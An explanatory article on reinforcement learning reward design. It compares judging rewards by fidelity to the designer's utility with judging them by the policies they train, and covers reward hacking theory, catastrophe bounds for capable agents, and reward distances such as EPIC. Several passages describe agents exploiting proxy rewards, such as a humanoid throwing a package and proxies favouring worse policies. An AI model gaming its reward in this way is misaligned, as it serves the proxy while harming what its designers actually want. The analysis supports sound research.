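# Judging a reward function by the policies it produces or by its fidelity to the designer's utility

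## Rewards, policies and what the designer wants

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, such as a game player, robot controller or language model, by trial and error. The program acts, a rule called the reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that its later actions earn higher scores. Researchers disagree about what makes a reward function correct. Some hold that it should state what the designer wants, while others hold that it only needs to train a program that behaves as the designer wants. A reward function can state what the designer wants but train a program that behaves differently, or it can train the desired behavior without stating what the designer wants.

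### The training loop

The agent is the program being trained, and the environment is everything it acts on. For a robot arm, the agent is the control program, and the environment includes the table, the objects on it and usually the arm's own motors. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function outputs a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, so changing the policy means changing the network's parameters, the numbers inside it.

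Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting for less. In Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the return from step *t* onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return. The same reward after 17 steps adds 0.84, so the quicker policy comes out slightly ahead. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward would count. The designer's choice of $\gamma$ can therefore change which behavior earns the most, even when the reward function stays the same.

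Training repeats a loop in which the current policy runs for a while, the reward function scores what happened, and the learner updates the policy. "Learner" here means the training algorithm together with its settings, starting policy and training budget. The reward function affects the policy only through these updates, and once training stops the policy can run without it. In the methods below, a large reward for something the agent never did during training has no effect on the policy.

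### How learners use reward

Value learners estimate how much return each action will bring, and then mostly pick the action with the highest estimate. The standard example is Q-learning. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action *a* in each state *s*, and after every step from *s* to a new state *s′* it corrects that number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

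The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Estimates therefore pass from each state to the one before it. Murphy works through a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 1$ and every estimate starting at 0. In the first episode the agent wanders to the end, and only the last square's estimate rises, to 1. In the second episode the middle square's estimate rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third the first square's rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Until some episode reaches the end, every estimate stays at 0 and gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Q-learning has been proven to find the best policy if the estimates are stored in a table and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. With a neural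 network in place of the table, the estimates can diverge.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs an episode, works out the return that followed each action, and shifts the parameters $\theta$ so that well-rewarded actions become likelier:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_k \gamma^{k-1}\,(G_k - b(s_k))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

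Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*, and the term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability. The baseline *b* is typically the expected return from that state. Subtracting it makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. An action's return minus the baseline is called its advantage. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches by learning value estimates to help guide the policy's updates. Policy-gradient methods also have a guarantee, though a weaker one. For many common kinds of policy, they converge to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change would improve.

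Neither guarantee covers a real training run, which stops after a finite number of steps. The policy that training produces can be quite different from the policy that would earn the most reward, and much of the dispute over reward functions is about which of the two to examine.

### Language models

A language model is a policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by picking tokens one after another. The prompt is the starting state, the tokens are the actions, and the reward usually comes only when the answer is complete. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from checking the answer against a known solution or a set of tests, and is then called a verifiable reward. For summaries or poems, it usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Policy-based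 and actor-critic methods dominate this kind of training, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from a comparison among answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. In *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), a rule-based checker gives 1 to a correct answer and −1 to a wrong one. Suppose that two answers out of eight are correct. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers likelier and the wrong ones rarer. Had the checker given 1 and 0 instead, the advantages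 would have come out exactly the same. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) lists this indifference to the scale of the reward among the method's benefits, along with lower variance. Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation, as in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and then the scale matters again.

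If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The same happens if all eight are right. The experiments in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used groups of eight. Runs with a finer-grained reward replaced any group whose rewards were all equal. The control runs with a binary reward kept such groups, because replacing them would have hidden the lack of learning that the control was meant to show.

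Training usually also penalizes a language model for drifting too far from the starting model. What it learns therefore depends on the reward, the starting model and the answers it happened to produce during training.

### Lifting a cube

People often use "the reward" for any of four different things. A robot task from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward writing, helps distinguish them. The designer wants a robot arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds.

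The designer's utility is what the designer really wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. It includes the two-second hold and probably many things nobody thought to mention, such as moving smoothly and leaving the rest of the table alone. A written description can omit even the obvious parts. The study's example of a task description, "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker", omits the two-second requirement.

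The task measure is the score the designer uses to grade a trained policy. Papers also call it fitness, the task metric or the benchmark score. Here it is the share of test episodes that end in a successful two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. An arm that jerks while holding the cube scores as well as a steady one, although a human rater in the study's example gives the jerky hold only 2 out of 5 for naturalness.

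The reward function scores the arm's behavior during training. In the example, it is the sum of three parts, $R = R_{\text{reach}} + R_{\text{lift}} + R_{\text{hold}}$, which reward reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it up. An episode in which the arm reaches the cube and then drops it earns some reward but adds nothing to the task measure.

The policy is the trained network that turns readings of the arm and the cube into motor commands. It need not contain anything that resembles the reward function. It may have learned to reach for the cube and lift it, but not to hold it.

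Each of these can change while others stay the same. If the designer replaces the three-part reward with a single 1 for a successful hold, the utility and the task measure don't change, but the trained policy may get much worse. If the designer trains for twice as long, only the policy changes.

The gap between task measure and utility also appears in practice. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. A reward written by Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model drafts reward code, produced a policy that threw the package to the target. Because the benchmark's success test checks only whether the task goal was reached, Lee and colleagues also used a vision-language model to rate from videos how well each policy's behavior matched the instruction.

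The literature's inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the designer's preferences as themselves a reward function, $r^*$, and has the agent optimize a proxy, $\hat{r}$, because the preferences are too complex to specify exactly. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) write *M* for the true task metric, *r* for the reward function and $\pi_{r,D}$ for the policy that learner *D* produces from *r*. Their notation usefully shows that a policy depends on both the reward function and the learner.

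### Two standards

Under the fidelity standard, a reward function is correct to the degree that it matches the designer's utility, and under the policy standard, it is correct to the degree that policies trained on it do well on the task measure.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) give a recent version of the fidelity standard. They want a reward that "faithfully reflects intended preferences over trajectories", where a trajectory is the full record of states and actions in an episode. If the designer prefers one trajectory to another, the preferred one should receive more reward. This definition doesn't refer to a learner, so in principle the designer could check a reward function without training anything.

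Lee and colleagues define the goal of reward design differently:

$$R^\star \in \arg\max_{R}\; S(L(E,R),\, I)$$

The learner *L* takes the environment *E* and a candidate reward *R* and returns a policy, and *S* scores that policy against the instruction *I*. The best reward is the one whose policy scores highest, an idea that goes back to the optimal reward problem. Because the policy depends on the learner, the same reward function can be right for one learner and wrong for another.

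Examples from Booth and colleagues and from Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, cover all four combinations.

| | Trained policies do well | Trained policies do badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward matches the utility** | Go: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 otherwise | Dota 2: reward for winning, penalty for losing |
| **Reward does not match it** | Hungry Thirsty: pays for drinking when only eating counts | Gran Turismo: pays for progress around the track |

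The Go reward comes from AlphaGo, the program that mastered the game with neural networks and search. Even for this reward, the designers had to choose a computable rule for who had won, because the end of a game of Go is not always clear-cut.

The Dota 2 entry in the table is less conclusive than it looks. OpenAI's team reported that an agent trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly than one with a hand-built reward, and that its progress plateaued partway. This shows that such a sparse reward (one that is zero almost everywhere) failed within a given training budget, but it doesn't prove that the reward could never have worked.

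Sony AI's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo learned to follow a fast opponent and collect reward for progress without risking a collision. Adding a reward for passing helped it learn to overtake.

Hungry Thirsty is a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the task measure counts the steps on which it is not hungry. In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched for the reward that worked best in a version of this world. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry only, 1.0 for thirsty only and 0.5 for neither. This reward can rank outcomes differently from the task measure. It gives a total of 7.0 for nine steps without hunger, five of them thirsty, but only 5.0 for ten steps without hunger or thirst, which the task measure ranks higher. A curiosity bonus, which rewards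 novelty regardless of the task, can also produce good policies despite not matching the task measure.

A reward's row also depends on how strict the fidelity standard is. Booth and colleagues count a reward function as encoding the task if the best policy under it is also the best policy under the true metric. Shi and Knox require the reward to order all trajectories as the designer would, including bad ones that no good policy would produce. A reward can rank those bad trajectories wrongly and still have the right best policy.

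## The case for a reward that states what the designer wants

Textbooks support the fidelity standard. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig advise designers to define a performance measure by what they want to happen in the environment, rather than by how they think the agent should behave. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give almost the same advice for reinforcement learning, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. A designer who knows something about good play can build that knowledge into the starting policy or the initial value estimates, and reward only winning.

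This advice assumes that a reward can express what the designer wants. Sutton's reward hypothesis makes that assumption explicit by stating that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped the field. If the hypothesis is false, some goals have no reward that faithfully expresses them.

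### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

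- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together these conditions guarantee a utility *u* for each history, such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. A reward then follows easily, by paying the change in *u* at each step. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. For these, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Put the same step *t* in front of two histories A and B,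 and the difference in utility between them must change by a factor that depends only on *t*:

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward *r* satisfies $u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. This is the ordinary return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. The result also covers a designer who observes more than the agent does.

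Goals with hard limits violate the independence condition. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest trips possible with an average of at most one collision per 1,000 trips. Plan A takes 20 minutes a trip and causes 0.5 collisions per 1,000 trips. Plan B takes 15 minutes but causes 1.5, so the company prefers A. Now suppose that half of all trips must follow a third plan, which takes 30 minutes and never causes a collision. Choosing B for the other half then gives an overall average of 0.75 collisions per 1,000 trips, which is within the limit, and 22.5 minutes a trip, compared with 25 for A, so the company now prefers B. No reward maximized in expectation can reproduce this reversal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives have the same structure, because they act as minimum requirements.

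In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways a designer might state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward ranks exactly those four above all others.

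A smaller example shows how this happens. An agent moves between two states, has two actions in each, and should take a different action in each state. If both policies that do this earn the highest possible return, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so a policy that takes the same action everywhere is optimal too. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats Markov rewards as a notation for goals and restates the theorem as a limit on that notation. Such tasks are not rare. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, they nearly always found some sets that no reward could express.

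Some of these failures are easy to repair. If the state also records the agent's previous move, a penalty for changing direction expresses the grid task. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to their fifth condition and note that a richer state resolves it. Hard limits are harder to repair, because adding information to the state does not generally turn them into a single reward to maximize.

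Abel and colleagues also found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know where the agent will act before judging whether a reward is faithful.

### What a faithful reward offers

A designer can catch an unfaithful reward before training by adding up the rewards for two trajectories, one clearly worse than the other, and checking whether the worse one gets the higher total.

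A faithful reward also stays faithful when the learner changes. Knox and colleagues regard the reward as part of the problem and the learner as part of the solution, and they object to changing a problem to suit one candidate solution. A faithful reward may still train a particular learner badly, as the win-or-lose reward did in Dota 2. The designer can then improve the learner, or wait for a better one, without reconsidering what the task is.

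The strongest argument is that when the return equals the designer's utility, even a powerful optimizer can raise the expected return only by raising the expected utility by the same amount. If the reward instead includes a bonus for something that merely tends to accompany good driving, such as staying near the center of the lane, a stronger learner may find ways to collect the bonus at the expense of everything else. Knox and colleagues contrast this with a penalty for fuel use, which the designer does care about. The learner may trade fuel against safety, but if the weights are right, any trade that raises the return also raises the overall utility.

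### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, ten of them in detail. For nine of those, they could estimate the total reward in two imaginary scenarios. In one, the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

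The other two ranked the drives correctly but failed a test based on gambles, which finds the crash rate at which driving becomes no better than staying parked. For example, if a reward function gives 1 point per kilometer and subtracts 50 for a crash, the two are equal at one crash every 50 kilometers. A designer who wants fewer than one crash per million kilometers would need a penalty of more than a million. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.) A faithful reward therefore has to rank outcomes correctly and also get the sizes of the differences between them right.

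One objection is that a heavy crash penalty may teach an inexperienced agent to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded particular ways of driving. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the learner produced a satisfactory policy.

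Knox and colleagues object that tuning a reward by trial and error fits it to one learner and one training length. Researchers may then train the final policy for longer or use the reward in untested situations. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the one researchers tuned it with. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, which they count as part of the solution, and when watching a trained policy changes the designer's mind about what the task measure should be. At the time they knew of no research on the consequences of the practice, which Booth and colleagues have since studied in experts.

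A defender of the policy standard could reply that the tuning worked. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published policies, and they suspect that trial and error had removed any. They analyzed the rewards without retraining the cars, so they didn't show that any car would learn to crash. Still, a reward function that gives a higher reward for crashing than for parking is a poor choice for a stronger learner. Their check also detects errors without measuring their overall size, which reward distances are meant to measure.

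### Rewards that are almost right

Few designers can match their utility exactly, so much depends on how safe a near miss is. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a strict test. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under a proxy reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true one. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

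$$J_1(\pi') > J_1(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi') < J_2(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no policy change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic, [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms, so this pair of true reward and proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0], the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen, the one room it omits, is worth no more to the owner than either room it rewards.

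That holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can act at random, the [1, 1, 0] proxy fails too. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every finite environment. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

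1. For each state *s* and action *a*, let $F_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes *a* in *s*, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$.
2. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and each reward is an arrow in that space. Moving along the arrow raises the return. (Any part of the arrow that points out of the space the policies occupy adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can be dropped.)
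3. The policies that give every action some probability fill a region with volume. From any point in this region, a small step in any available direction leads to another policy.
4. If the arrows $R_1$ and $R_2$ point in different directions, a small step along $R_1/|R_1| - R_2/|R_2|$ goes forward along $R_1$ and backward along $R_2$. It raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable.

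There are only two exceptions to this. If the arrows point the same way, the rewards are equivalent and rank all policies identically. If one arrow has zero length, that reward is trivial and gives every policy the same return.

Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because either set still fills a region with volume. The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all the fully deterministic ones. Every reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, which is why the robot that couldn't act at random had a safe proxy.

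The theorem supports the fidelity standard's demand for exactness, because any non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward can favor some change in policy that is worse under the true reward. But it also means that even a very close proxy carries no guarantee. A reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes is a proxy for everything else people care about, so on this argument it would have to encode broad human values to be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a reward. They suggest treating learned rewards as "auxiliaries to policy learning", used to train a policy in a controlled setting, with separate checks on the policy before deployment. Designers would then justify deployment largely with evidence about the policy rather than the reward.

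Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition may be too strict to support so large a conclusion. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the two disagree only slightly, or only about policies that no learner would find. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. They propose counting only disagreements above some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. They also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimizing a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

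### Very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* addresses the case where optimization is as strong as it can be. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which is at most what the best untrained policy would achieve. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent one pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the designer's true preferences:

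$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here *p* is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best reward function a designer could pick without any relevant information. The term $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two biased coins. Roughly, it gives the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, and $1/p$ is the number of alternatives needed in case some outcomes are unattainable.

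How demanding this is depends on the numbers. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$ and *p* at one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. In its example of a coding agent, the paper supposes that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of them. No designer could meet that requirement, but it is that large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

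The theorem also assumes that the reward scores only outcomes, not actions, and that the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment. True rewards must be independent of which outcomes the agent can attain and of one another, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. This second condition is a strong assumption, because people usually state preferences as general rules. A second theorem relaxes it by letting groups of outcomes share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of one another.

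If the assumptions hold, the result strengthens the argument that an unfaithful reward becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable. It gives much less support to the advice to write a faithful reward in advance, since it implies that nobody could supply enough information. The paper instead proposes limiting the agent's capabilities or updating the reward as the agent acts. It proves that even a proxy containing very little information can produce better results than the best untrained policy, if optimization is weak enough and the untrained policies meet a mild condition. It leaves open whether continual updating would avert catastrophe, and whether the danger extends to systems whose training has ended, which no longer explicitly maximize any reward.

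## How the distance between two reward functions is measured

Almost every proxy reward can favor a policy change that the designer would reject, so the designer needs to know how much harm a particular mismatch can do. A reward distance is meant to measure this by comparing two reward functions directly, usually without training a policy on either.

Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work. If a designer multiplies every reward by 1,000, all policies keep their ranking, but the difference from the original is enormous. If one reward pays 0.001 for reaching a goal and another charges 0.001 for it, the difference is tiny, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other. A useful distance has to ignore changes that don't matter:

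- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Shifting adds the same constant to every step. This is harmless only if the agent can't change how long an episode lasts.
- Potential-based shaping gives each state *s* a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policies unchanged.
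- Redistribution applies when an action can lead to several next states. It moves reward from one of them to another while keeping the action's average reward the same. Rewards for impossible moves can change freely.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced the first of these distances, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They worried that a trained policy can hide errors in the learned reward. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

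EPIC begins by converting each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of a reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here *S* and *S′* are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and *A* is a randomly drawn action. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving *s′*, then subtracts the average reward for leaving *s* and the discounted average reward over *S*, *A* and *S′*. If shaping raises the potential of *s*, every reward for leaving *s* drops by the same amount, and subtracting their average cancels the drop.

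EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change its correlation with another reward. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. Gleave and colleagues found roughly this distance between rewards for running and for backflipping in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

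*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) compared learned rewards with hand-written ones on four simulated robot-arm tasks. One older method's distance from the hand-written reward was 0.70 or 0.71 on all four tasks, no closer than an unrelated reward. The new method's distances were between 0.47 and 0.54, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.55, a larger gain than the drop in distance might suggest.

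### Three states by hand

An example world has three states, called start, middle and goal. At each step the agent can move to any state or stay where it is, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The sparse reward pays 3 for every step that ends at the goal. The shaped reward adds potential-based shaping, with potentials of 0, 2 and 4 for start, middle and goal. The third reward pays 3 for every step that ends at the goal and, by mistake, for every step that ends in the middle.

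| Move | Sparse | Shaped | Wrong bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| start → middle | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| start → goal | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| middle → start | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| middle → middle | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| middle → goal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| goal → start | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| goal → middle | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| goal → goal | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The sparse and shaped columns look quite different, and the Pearson distance between them is 0.33 before they are converted to canonical form. The conversion uses the average reward for leaving each state, with all states weighted equally. For the shaped reward, these averages are 2 for start, 0 for middle and −2 for goal, and the overall average is 0. The canonical reward for moving from start to goal is then 5 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0 = 2, and for moving from goal to start it is −4 + 0.5 × 2 + 2 − 0 = −1. Across all nine moves, it is 2 for those that end at the goal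 and −1 for the rest. The sparse reward has the same canonical form, so the EPIC distance between the two is 0.

For the reward with the wrong bonus, the canonical values are −2 for moves ending at start and 1 for moves ending at middle or goal. Multiplying these by the sparse reward's values (−1, −1 and 2) and adding gives 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. Each reward's squared values add up to 6, so the correlation is 3/6 and the distance is $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$.

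As the bonus grows, the distance rises gradually, but the loss under the sparse reward jumps from zero to total. With a bonus of 2, the distance is 0.35 and the best policy still goes to the goal, so nothing is lost. With a bonus of 4, the distance is 0.60 and the best policy stays in the middle forever, so it gets no sparse reward. With a bonus of 6, the distance reaches 0.71, the value for unrelated rewards, even though this reward function still gives the full reward for reaching the goal.

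### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the return lost, under the true reward, by using one policy instead of the best one. Gleave and colleagues proved that if $\pi_A^*$ is the best policy under $R_A$ and $\pi_B^*$ the best under $R_B$, then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $G_{R_A}$ is the expected return under $R_A$ and $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of its rewards. The constant *K* is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the coverage distribution.

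In the three-state world, with all nine moves weighted equally, *K* is 9. Taking $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ as the root-mean-square reward, $\sqrt{3}$, the bound for the reward with a bonus of 3 is about 249. But no policy can lose more than 6, the return from going to the goal at every step, so the bound is useful here only for distances below about 0.012. Its value is mostly theoretical. As the distance shrinks to zero, so does the regret, even if the rules of the environment change.

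In practice, EPIC distance predicted policies' returns better than its bound guarantees. Gleave and colleagues trained policies on four learned rewards in PointMaze, where a simulated point has to get around a wall. Two rewards had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one, and their policies had average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies averaged −27 and −31.

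A reward called Mirage was built to fool the method. It matched the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when measured on moves from random exploration, but the policy trained on it scored −30. Mixing random and expert moves raised the distance to 0.40. Any test of a reward, including training a policy on it, can miss errors in places that were not visited during the test.

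### Impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so computing it requires rewards for moves that may be impossible, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written reward function gives some sensible value for such a move, but a neural network may output almost any number because its training data included nothing like it.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, fixed most of this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps the Pearson distance but draws next states from a model of the environment:

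$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here *S′* is a state the agent could reach from *s*, and *S″* is a state it could reach from *s′*. Only the last term can still involve impossible moves, because it pairs *S′* with *S″*, but these moves are usually close to possible ones.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in a game where the agent must reach a target while avoiding bouncing balls. They trained a network to copy a shaped version of the true reward. The EPIC distance between the copy and the true reward was 0.69, almost as large as for an unrelated reward, while the DARD distance was 0.03. Policies trained on the copy did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, so DARD was much more accurate. In a robot-arm task, EPIC wrongly rated a learned reward whose policies earned 33 as closer to the true reward than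 one whose policies earned 82.

DARD can also be unreliable. When all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps, small errors in the learned reward can dominate the comparison.

Both distances also work poorly with small samples. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 × 10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They add further averages to the canonical form so that the distance depends less on transitions missing from the sample.

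### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a whole family of distances, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. Gleave is one of the authors, so the paper's criticism of EPIC comes partly from EPIC's own inventor. The recipe has three steps:

1. Canonicalize: replace each reward with a standard version, so that rewards differing only by shaping or redistribution become identical.
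2. Normalize: divide the result by its size, which removes scale. (A reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.)
3. Compare: measure the distance between the two results, for example as the square root of the summed squared differences.

Skalse and Abate had proved that scaling, shaping and redistribution are the only changes to a reward function that preserve its ranking of all policies in a given environment. A STARC distance is therefore zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Unlike STARC distances, EPIC and DARD don't remove redistribution.

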